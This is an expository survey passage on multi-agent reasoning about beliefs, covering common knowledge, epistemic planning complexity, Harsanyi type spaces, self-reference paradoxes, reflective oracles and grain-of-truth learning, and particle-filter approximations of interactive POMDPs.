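In a diagram of the worlds, $\varphi$ is common knowledge at a world if it holds in every world that can be reached from there by a chain of arrows of any length, using any agents' arrows.

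A few layers of nested belief are not always enough in practice, as the coordinated attack problem shows. Two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy in the valley only if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends a confirmation. If that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure that it did. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge, but the next layer is still missing because the sender doesn't know that the message arrived.

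Suppose the generals had a safe procedure by which they attack after $n$ deliveries but not after fewer. Whoever sent the last message has the same information whether or not it arrived, so they attack in both cases. For the procedure to be safe, the other general must also attack even if the message was lost. So $n-1$ deliveries are enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every number of deliveries down to one, so generals who wouldn't attack without any message can never safely attack.

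Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. *Common knowledge revisited* gives Halpern and Moses's general result. Whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. But if messages may fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them.

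A public announcement can create common knowledge, which unreliable messengers can't. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, children with mud on their foreheads can see each other's mud but not their own. In the two-child case, Alice and Bob are both muddy. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time.

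Before the announcement, Alice couldn't have argued this way, because for all she knew, she was clean, and in that case Bob would not have known that anyone was muddy. Of the four possible worlds, the father's statement removes the one in which both children are clean, and the two answers of "no" remove the two in which only one is muddy. Telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped them.

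### Planning for what others will believe

An agent that can predict how events change beliefs can also choose actions to change them. In *epistemic planning*, the agent has a starting model, a set of actions represented as event models, and a goal, which can be any statement about facts and beliefs. It looks for a sequence of actions after which the goal is true.

In Bolander's example, Anne plans to deceive Sally. Anne's goal is for the marble to be in the box while Sally believes it is in the basket. If Anne moves the marble at once, Sally sees her, and the update gives Sally a true belief. If Anne first asks Sally to go outside and then moves the marble, she reaches the goal in two steps. The search uses no rule about deception, and it could also find a way to inform Sally, or to inform her without a third person noticing. The belief itself can be the goal here, whereas an I-POMDP agent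 can arrive at similar plans but normally only because Sally's later behaviour will affect its reward.

### How hard these problems are

Computer scientists classify problems by the time and memory they need in the worst case. A *PSPACE-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. *EXPTIME-hard* problems provably require exponential time. A "-complete" problem is hard for its class and also belongs to it.

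The oldest question is *satisfiability*, or whether a description of who knows and believes what could be true in any model. For several agents, this is PSPACE-hard in both S5 and KD45, and EXPTIME-hard once the description can mention common knowledge (Verbrugge 2023, *Reasoning about Reasoning about Reasoning*). Verbrugge uses these results to ask whether people can reason this way.

Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, study how hard it is to decide whether a statement about beliefs is true after a given sequence of updates. This task is closer to what people do, since it resembles following a story. The paper proves that it is PSPACE-complete, again for both knowledge and belief.

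They then looked for the feature of a story that makes it hard. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a set of features if the time it takes may explode as those features grow, but rises only polynomially with everything else. They considered seven features, including the number of agents, the number of basic facts and the nesting depth of the statement. They found tractability for one pair, the number of updates $u$ and the largest number of events $e$ in any update, because these limit the size of the final model:

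$$|W_{\text{final}}| \le |W_0|\, e^{u}$$

With two events per update, four updates turn one world into at most 16, while 40 updates can turn it into about a trillion.

The problem is NP-hard even for statements with a nesting depth of one, so probably no method is always fast. Nesting depth is not the source of this difficulty, because once the final model is available, answering a deeper question only requires following more arrows, which takes polynomial time. In one of the proofs, the updates create a separate world for every way of answering a list of yes-or-no questions, and this list can be long even when no agent thinks about another's thoughts.

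This contradicts a common assumption among cognitive scientists that long chains of "I think that you think" make theory of mind intractable. People do struggle with such chains, but van de Pol and colleagues suggest that this may have other causes, such as limited working memory. Bolander's versions of the false-belief tests need at most four events per action, so they are easy by this measure. Whether everyday situations are equally simple is an open empirical question, and it isn't obvious what counts as one "event" in a real conversation.

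#### Planning without a guarantee

Planning is harder still, because the agent must search through sequences of actions of any length. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Andersen showed in 2011 that the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always tell correctly whether a plan exists. Aucher and Bolander proved in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* that this remains true when actions change only beliefs and no physical facts, even with just two agents in S5 or one agent in S4, a weaker logic of knowledge without axiom 5.

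*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settles a case that Bolander had listed as an open question. In this case, actions change no physical facts, and their preconditions may mention beliefs but not beliefs about beliefs. The proof uses a type of tile puzzle, and no program can solve every puzzle of this type. Each tile has one string of digits on top and another below. The goal is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom strings match, using each kind of tile as often as you like. For example, laying the tile 0 over 01 and then the tile 11 over 1 gives 011 in both rows.

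Achilleos turns any set of tiles into a planning problem. In the first stage, each action adds a tile by extending two chains of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. In the second stage, each action removes the last digit from both chains, which works only if the digits match. A plan that removes everything exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide whether any puzzle has a solution.

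Planning becomes decidable under various restrictions. The table combines results from *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* and Achilleos.

| Restriction on the planning problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects concern only physical facts | Decidable |
| Preconditions concern only physical facts, and actions change only beliefs | PSPACE-complete |
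| All actions are public announcements | NP-complete |
| One agent that satisfies axiom 5, preconditions don't nest beliefs, and actions change only beliefs | NP-complete |

Anne's plan belongs in the first row because moving a marble and leaving a room depend only on physical facts, including who can see whom. A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve, and the known upper bound on the running time here is a tower of exponentials whose height is one more than the nesting depth of the goal.

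Another way to regain decidability is to restrict what agents can know about each other. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* adds an axiom to S5 by which, if Sally knows that Anne knows something, Anne also knows that Sally knows it. That excludes stories like the one at the window, where Sally knows that Anne knows where the marble is, but Anne doesn't know that Sally knows. Achilleos reads the undecidability results more hopefully, concluding that the nesting depth of preconditions may be the wrong measure of difficulty. Limiting plan length, for instance, also makes the problem decidable, whatever the depth.

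### What probabilities add

In a logical model, one can trace every belief to its source. Sally believes the marble is in the basket because her arrow from $e_0$ leads to $e_1$, and it leads there because she couldn't see Anne. Because arrows can loop, a model with two or three worlds can represent beliefs of every depth, whereas an I-POMDP stops at a chosen level. Common knowledge, which no finite level contains, can be checked in the model like any other statement.

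The drawback of a purely logical model is that it treats each world as either possible or impossible, with no probabilities. In the tiger game, the player opens a door once the growls have made it sure enough. In a purely logical model, both worlds remain possible however many growls come from the same side, so the player never has a reason to stop listening. The same limitation makes the generals more cautious than they need to be. If each messenger independently gets through with probability 0.9, A can send three at once, and at least one will arrive with probability 0.999. A general who can accept a risk of one in a thousand may reasonably attack, even though the plan is still not common knowledge.

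Certainty also causes trouble when a belief turns out to be false. Suppose Sally comes back, looks in the basket and finds it empty. This event has the precondition that the marble isn't in the basket, so the update removes world $v$, the only world she considered possible, and leaves her with no arrows. With no possible worlds to make a statement false, she now believes everything, including that the marble is still in the basket, and axiom D fails. A Bayesian who was 99% sure the marble was in the basket would change her mind, but one who was completely sure would have much the same problem as Sally.

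Bolander proposes handling such cases, and lies, with *plausibility models*, which rank worlds so that an agent can fall back on the next most plausible ones. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) says that reasoning about several agents' knowledge is well understood, but that real actions and sensors are often uncertain, so agents can hold only beliefs. Other logicians add numbers, as in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026).

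Product update also leaves out goals, because it derives beliefs from events but doesn't infer what someone wants from their behaviour. It treats Harold's walk to the locked library as just an event, and even predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires assuming that she wants her marble. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, therefore treat game theory as a complement to the logical approach. In their framework, an agent's goals are part of its rewards, and it revises its estimate of how deeply others reason as it watches them play. The two approaches already overlap in the food-truck model, where the factor for what the student can see from each position plays the same role as Bolander's conditional arrows. The factor for the choice of action lets the model infer what the student wants from behaviour, which the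 logic can't do.

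## Infinite regress and self-reference

In 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi introduced a way to describe beliefs of every depth using probabilities. Logical models can also represent every depth, but without probabilities, and interactive POMDPs use probabilities but represent beliefs only up to a chosen level.

### Types that contain every level

Harsanyi studied games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. In such a game, Ann's best move depends on what she believes about Bob's payoffs, what she believes he believes about hers, and so on. Nobody could write out this whole *belief hierarchy* layer by layer, so Harsanyi instead gave each player a set of possible *types*. Each type has a probability distribution over the facts and the other player's types. As Siniscalchi (2007) points out in *Epistemic Game Theory*, Harsanyi explicitly noted that the method wasn't limited to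 beliefs about payoffs, and that its strength was how easily it represented beliefs about beliefs.

Suppose Ann and Bob are each wondering whether a café is open, and each has two possible types.

| Type | Probability that the café is open and the other player is... | Probability that the café is closed and the other player is... |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 | 0.8 (Bob 1) | 0.2 (Bob 2) |
| Ann 2 | 0.3 (Bob 1) | 0.7 (Bob 2) |
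| Bob 1 | 0.9 (Ann 1) | 0.1 (Ann 2) |
| Bob 2 | 0.4 (Ann 1) | 0.6 (Ann 2) |

Ann 1 is 80% sure that the café is open. She is also 80% sure that she is dealing with Bob 1, who is 90% sure that it is open. Bob 1 is 90% sure that he is dealing with Ann 1, so he is 90% sure that she is 80% sure that the café is open. We can keep reading the table this way indefinitely, so its four rows are enough to describe an infinite hierarchy of beliefs for each type.

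But this table also leaves out most of the beliefs that people could have. Ann can't even consider the possibility that Bob is 65% sure, for example. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir removed this restriction by constructing a *universal type space*, which contains every coherent hierarchy. A hierarchy is coherent if its layers agree. Ann can't be 80% sure that the café is open in her first layer and only 50% sure in the layer that adds what Bob thinks. Under mild mathematical conditions, the universal space satisfies

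$$T_{\text{Ann}} \cong \Delta(S \times T_{\text{Bob}}), \qquad T_{\text{Bob}} \cong \Delta(S \times T_{\text{Ann}})$$

where $S$ is the set of possible facts, $\Delta(X)$ is the set of probability distributions over $X$, and $\cong$ means that the members of the two sets pair off exactly. Each of Ann's types has one distribution over the facts and Bob's types, and each such distribution belongs to one of her types. Unlike the levels of an I-POMDP, Ann's types and Bob's types cover each other, and there is no higher level left to add.

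An infinite hierarchy of beliefs is therefore a coherent mathematical object, but this doesn't help an agent much in choosing an action. The universal space has as many types as there are real numbers, so most have no finite description that a program could store. Even a type that fits in a small table specifies only what a player believes. To work out what Bob will do, Ann needs his best response to what he expects of her, and that depends on a choice she hasn't made yet.

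### Two programs that predict each other

The obvious way for a program to predict another program is to run it. If both players in a game try this, player 1 simulates player 2, who simulates player 1, and neither ever finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe this regress in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They compare it to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

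A cleverer program might find a way to predict the other without running it. In matching pennies, however, no method can work for both players. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and suppose that two deterministic programs each predict the other exactly. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ, so their moves must satisfy

$$a_1 = a_2, \qquad a_2 = 1 - a_1$$

Together these give $a_1 = 1 - a_1$, which is false for both 0 and 1. At least one program must therefore predict wrongly, fail to answer, or not play its best response.

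This is a *diagonal argument*. Georg Cantor used one to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of heads and tails. Given any list of such sequences, we can build a new one by taking the opposite of the first entry in the first sequence, the opposite of the second entry in the second sequence, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list.

The equation does have a solution, one half, if $a_1$ can be a probability. This matches the usual advice for the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that an opponent who can predict your choice will win, so you should randomise to make your choice unpredictable even to yourself.

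Two agents that simulate each other can run forever even when their equations have a solution. For the two people in the corridor, who each want to step left if the other does, the equations are $a_1 = a_2$ and $a_2 = a_1$. These have two solutions, but two programs that simulated each other would never reach either. Simulation works if it goes only one way, which is why modellers usually fix the number of levels in practice.

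### The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

Self-reference can also cause trouble for players who don't have to compute anything. Brandenburger and Keisler's *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* shows that this situation is impossible: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." An *assumption* here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs about the other player. If Bob assumes something about Ann, he considers possible exactly the states of mind in which it is true of her.

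The problem appears when we ask, as in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016), whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she does believe this. If she does, then because she knows her own mind, she can tell that his assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If she doesn't, then what she thinks Bob assumes about her is false, and she can tell that too, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction.

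The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox is a two-person version of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that any belief model of a certain kind must have a "hole". If the players can describe each other in the analyst's language, there are statements they can think about but can't assume.

The universal type space remains consistent despite this result, because it needs a type for every probability distribution but not a type that assumes each property the analyst can define. Cantor showed that a set always has more subsets than members, so no model could have a state of mind for every subset of the other player's states. The probability distributions over the universal space, however, don't outnumber its types.

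Some models without holes also exist. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) proves that if a model had all the states of mind the paradox requires, every operation on statements would have a *fixed point*, meaning a statement equivalent to the result of applying the operation to it. The operation "not" has no fixed point, because no statement is equivalent to its own negation. The argument therefore produces no contradiction in a language without negation, and Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a complete model for a language of this kind. Adding more people doesn't avoid the paradox, which Abramsky and Zvesper extend to chains such as "Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes".

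*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which can be true although the speaker can't consistently believe it. The two are broadly alike, but the paper attributes the paradox to diagonalisation. An agent with a fixed number of levels never faces the paradox, because none of its beliefs can refer to a model that contains them.

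### Learning with a grain of truth

Players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's policies instead of working them out in advance. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the other's policies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its current beliefs. The main condition is that the prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability to the policy the other player actually follows.

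If $w_t(\pi)$ is the probability of policy $\pi$ before round $t$, and $\xi_t(a)$ is the probability that the player's overall forecast gives to move $a$, then after seeing the actual move $a_t$,

$$w_{t+1}(\pi) = w_t(\pi)\,\frac{\pi(a_t)}{\xi_t(a_t)}$$

Suppose the other agent's true policy is deterministic and the player initially gives it a probability of 1/1024. The policy always gives the actual move a probability of 1, so its own probability never falls. It at least doubles whenever the player's overall forecast gives the actual move a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most ten times, however long the game lasts, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the player initially gives the true policy a probability of zero, there is no such limit.

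Kalai and Lehrer proved that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come to predict each other accurately. Since each player best-responds to these predictions, their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, even though they aren't trying to reach one.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player always scores more in the current round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players consider only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of these policies never defects first. If a player thinks its opponent will probably defect in round 20, its best policy is to defect from round 19 onwards, which is also one of the policies considered. Each player's best policy is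 in this set whatever its prior, so the players eventually either cooperate forever or both defect forever.

If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, to the example's list of policies, the best response to the longer list is no longer on it. We could add the missing policy, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why this process may never end. Once player 2 takes player 1's best policy into account, player 2's beliefs change, so its own best policy may change to one that player 1 hasn't considered. Adding that policy may change player 1's best policy, and so on. The list therefore has to contain the best responses to itself from the start. It can't contain every policy, because there are uncountably many, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

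#### Nachbar's theorem

John Nachbar's results from 1997 and 2005 show how hard it is to find a suitable set of policies. According to Wyeth and colleagues' summary, in games like matching pennies no set can have all four of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set includes simple variations of its policies, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped.
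- **Purity:** for every randomising policy, the set includes a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The deterministic case shows the source of the conflict. Suppose player 1's policy is deterministic and in the set. By symmetry, the set also contains an opponent that does the same calculation and plays the opposite, so player 1 loses every round against it. But if player 1 learns to predict every policy in the set, it learns to predict this opponent and should then be able to win. Its policy therefore isn't close to a best response. If player 1 randomises instead, purity guarantees a deterministic version of its policy, and one can construct a similar opponent from that version.

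### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, possibly including questions that no program could answer. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015. A query to a reflective oracle $O$ asks whether a program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than a number $p$. $T$ may consult the same oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.

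If $O(T,x,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers "yes", it has to follow two rules:

$$\Pr(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\Pr(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

$T^O$ is $T$ running with access to the oracle. For a program that always gives an output, the second rule requires a "no" whenever the probability of a 1 is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle can answer either way or at random. If the program might run forever, the oracle can count the probability of that happening towards either output.

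The freedom to randomise prevents a contradiction when, for example, a program checks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies.

| How often the oracle says "yes" | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | "No" | No |
| 70% of the time | 0.3 | "No" | No |
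| Half the time | 0.5 | Any | Yes |
| Never | 1 | "Yes" | No |

Matching pennies works in the same way. Each player asks whether the other will play heads with probability greater than one half. After a "yes", player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails. If player 2's probability of heads were above one half, player 1 would always play heads, so player 2 would always play tails, a contradiction. A probability below one half fails for the same reason. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, so neither program has to toss a coin.

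#### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their set contains every policy that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can follow, including all the policies that ordinary computer programs can follow. If a program might fail to choose a move, the oracle fills in the missing probability, so every program yields a proper policy. A program with the oracle can also calculate a weighted average of the whole set, which a player can use to forecast an unknown opponent's moves.

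The best response to that forecast has to be in the set too. A program can estimate the value of each move as closely as it likes, but if two moves are equally good, no finite amount of precision will show this. The program therefore asks the oracle to compare them. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and heads is worth $V_H$ and tails $V_T$. The player describes a second program that outputs 1 with probability

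$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V_H - V_T + 1)$$

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If heads is worth 0.8 and tails 0.6, it is 0.6, so the oracle says "yes" and the player chooses heads. If the two are worth the same, it is exactly one half and the oracle can answer at random, which does no harm because both moves are equally good. The whole procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the set contains it.

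This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the set lacks purity. One policy in the set uses a numbered list of all programs. In round n, it queries the oracle for what program n would do in that round, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set differs from it in at least one round, so it has no deterministic counterpart in the set.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. In principle, this removes the depth limit that lets an opponent who reasons more deeply exploit an agent that reasons in levels.

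Reflective oracles are hard to compute. The original proof that they exist doesn't show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that searches through approximations. At stage $k$, an approximation answers the first $k$ queries to a precision of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm tests it by running the programs involved for $k$ steps, and tries another if the answers break the rules. The approximations converge on a true reflective oracle, but there is no general way to tell how close the current one is, so a player can't know when to stop and trust it. Computer scientists call an oracle that can be approximated this way *limit-computable*.

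Even a perfect oracle doesn't guarantee good play in a game whose rules the player doesn't know. A Bayesian player who believes that a move might do permanent damage may avoid it forever and never find out that it is harmless. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They prove that players who use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the game at first.

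### The proof for Bayesian players

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, point out that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution for the purely Bayesian players of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, and they supply the missing proof. In any computable repeated game, Bayesian players who forecast with the mixture of all the oracle policies eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The policies can also be limit-computable. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and so has no reason of its own to randomise.

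The result depends on exact ties. In 2001, Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young showed that if nature adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, players in games like matching pennies almost never learn to predict each other. A player's two moves are then almost never worth exactly the same, so rational players don't randomise, and an opponent who can predict a deterministic player can exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' forecasts enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value. Both theorems can be true because computable payoffs are so rare among the real numbers that a continuous random draw has zero probability of producing them. But that rarity makes it harder to use Wyeth and colleagues' theorem to explain why real players randomise.

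Wyeth and colleagues' theorem is about where learning from an opponent's play eventually leads. They don't claim that players should start with an equilibrium. Someone who has seen an opponent usually play rock, for example, may sensibly play paper.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans to maximize expected reward. But AIXI isn't computable, so it doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI. It also treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it predicts.

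In the new framework, an agent predicts a whole "universe" that contains both itself and its surroundings, so it forecasts its own actions as well as its observations. Its forecasts come from a *reflective universal inductor*, a weighted mixture of all suitable programs for universes, in which each program can query the mixture's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists and that its forecasts converge on the truth in any universe in the mixture, including universes that contain other agents using the same inductor. They also show how to build such agents with a reflective oracle.

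| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical query | Is this program more than 60% likely to output 1? | Given the history so far, is the next bit more than 60% likely to be 1? |
| Programs that may never answer | The oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability adds nothing to the forecast |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents have the same prior |
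| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Looks a limited number of steps ahead, with small errors |

Meulemans and colleagues call the result "infinite-order theory of mind". The agent consults a forecast that is already consistent with everyone else's use of the same forecast, rather than working through infinitely many levels. Reasoning step by step about what others think would give this agent no new information, but could help an imperfect agent approximate the ideal forecast.

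An agent that predicts itself can also treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of a program play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that believes its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$ expects $3q$ points from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is greater than 5/7. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's, and defecting scores more whatever the copy does. Philosophers have long argued about which reasoning is right. Meulemans and colleagues favour treating the choice as evidence, because the agent's decision is part of the world it is predicting. Their agents converge on what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent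 plays the best response according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents'.

Those beliefs can still be badly wrong about actions the agent never takes. It may believe that any departure from its usual policy would lead to disaster, and so never test this. A grain of truth doesn't help, because it guarantees accurate forecasts only of what actually happens. The receiver that rarely refused low offers in the ultimatum game was similarly stuck. Treating its own actions as evidence can make things worse, because the agent may take a departure from its policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach a best response by their own standards, even with a grain of truth. This problem goes away if they plan further and further ahead as time passes.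 More random exploration could correct the false beliefs, but the agent might do itself lasting damage.

### What real agents would have to share

No real agent can run either scheme exactly. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how quickly performance would suffer. They suggest that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents could serve as the inductor, since it predicts without simulating any agent. But their guarantees assume exact Bayesian updating, and training a network to approximate this is an open problem.

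Another obstacle is that all the agents have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Suppose each walker in the corridor asks whether the other is more likely than not to step left, and steps left if the answer is "yes". An oracle that answers "yes" to both walkers is consistent, as is one that answers "no" to both, and the walkers pass safely with either. But if one walker uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they collide, even though both oracles are consistent. The choice between the two equilibria is therefore built into the oracle, and walkers who don't share one would need a convention or some experience of each other to make that choice.

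## The cost of computation and how it is reduced

Without an oracle, an agent has to predict what others will do from its models of them, and the computation this takes grows quickly. In an I-POMDP, agent $i$ has to update a belief and solve a planning problem for every candidate model of agent $j$, including the models nested inside those models, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every move.

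According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), solving a nested model with $M$ models per level and a nesting depth of $l$ is equivalent to solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. If $M$ is 10, agent $i$ has to solve 10 POMDPs at level 1. At level 2, each of its ten models of agent $j$ contains ten models of $i$, so it has to solve 100, and at level 3 it has to solve 1,000.

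Each of these problems can be hard by itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that solving a finitely nested I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard if the agent plans a finite number of moves ahead, and undecidable if it plans infinitely far ahead. The same is true of a single POMDP, but modelling another agent multiplies the number of hard problems. The undecidability concerns exact answers, and an agent that discounts later rewards can still approximate the value of a belief as closely as it likes.

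Even writing down a nested belief can be hard. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief includes a curve over the possible values of $j$'s number. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such curves. Since a curve can have any shape, no fixed number of parameters can describe every possible curve, so every practical method has to leave something out.

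### Sampling the other agent's possible beliefs

A *particle filter* represents a belief as a set of samples, called particles. In the one-player tiger game, 500 "left" particles and 500 "right" particles could represent even odds. After a growl from the left, the filter gives each "left" particle a weight of 0.85 and each "right" particle a weight of 0.15. It then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights, and about 850 of them will be "left".

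The *interactive particle filter* in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* extends this to two or more agents. Each particle combines a state of the world with a model of $j$. For each particle, the filter solves the model to find $j$'s action and samples the next state of the world. It then makes one copy of the particle for each observation $j$ might have made, and updates $j$'s belief in each copy. Finally, it weights the copies by how likely $j$'s observation and $i$'s observation were, and draws $N$ of them.

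Suppose $i$ starts the two-player tiger game with only two particles, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right. In both, $j$ thinks the two sides are equally likely. Player $j$ listens and may hear a growl from either side, so the two particles become four. If $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak, the rescaled weights are 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, which are exactly the probabilities that the full I-POMDP update gives. Error arises when the filter draws two particles from these four. There is a 52% chance that both will be copies of the particle with weight 0.7225, which would leave $i$ certain that the tiger is on the left and that $j$ thinks the left is more likely. Drawing thousands of particles makes such errors small.

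The number of particles still grows exponentially with depth. At level 2, the belief of $j$ inside each particle is itself a set of $N$ particles, and so on. With 100 particles per set, there are 100 at the first level, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. If there are $K$ other agents, the filter has to solve on the order of $(KN)^l$ models at depth $l$, so a designer can reduce the total by choosing a smaller $N$ but can't remove the exponential growth.

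The paper compared the filter with a method that calculates the belief at regularly spaced grid points. The table shows how long one belief update took in the tiger game on a desktop computer from the 2000s.

| Level of $i$'s belief | Filter, 1,000 particles per set | Grid, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 seconds | 1 minute 25 seconds |
| 2 | 11 minutes 41 seconds | 77 minutes 3 seconds |

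The filter was about 250 times as fast as the grid at level 1, but less than 7 times as fast at level 2. It also needed considerably more particles at level 2 to reach similar accuracy.

Planning further ahead takes more computation because the number of possible histories grows with each move. A player in this game has three actions and six possible observations, so it could hold any of 18 beliefs at the second move, 324 at the third and more than 100,000 at the fifth. The filter doesn't reduce these numbers, and a planner that used it ran out of memory at five moves. The paper's remedy is to also sample $i$'s future observations and plan only for the sampled ones. This cut the time for a three-move plan from 104 seconds to 15, and made a seven-move plan possible in 12 minutes. It helped much less in a game where a drone searches for a moving target, because the drone has only three possible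 observations and the samples usually included most of them.

The plans were good. With 1,000 particles and three moves, the worst plan earned 2.8 points less than the best possible one. The paper also proves an upper limit on the loss, but the limit is about 78 points in this case, so it guarantees little. It applies only to level 1, because at deeper levels a small error in estimating $j$'s belief can change the action that $i$ predicts. For example, if $j$ opens a door when it is more than 90% sure, and $i$ estimates 89% instead of 91%, $i$ will predict that $j$ listens.

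One suggestion is to use fewer particles at each deeper level, since more deeply nested beliefs probably matter less. If each level had half as many particles in total as the one above, starting with 1,000 would require fewer than 2,000 altogether. But the second level would then have only one particle for every two at the first, so this could work only if many particles shared the same inner model. Giving each of the 1,000 outer particles its own 500 inner particles would still require half a million inner particles.

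### Merging models that lead to the same behaviour

Agent $i$ usually needs $j$'s belief only to predict what $j$ will do. In the tiger game, a level-0 player with one move left listens whenever its belief in "left" is between 0.1 and 0.9, so $i$ can treat beliefs of 0.5 and 0.7 as the same. The player can hold infinitely many beliefs, but they lead to only three actions. Two models are *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same plan, and $i$ can merge them without losing anything it needs to predict $j$'s actions.

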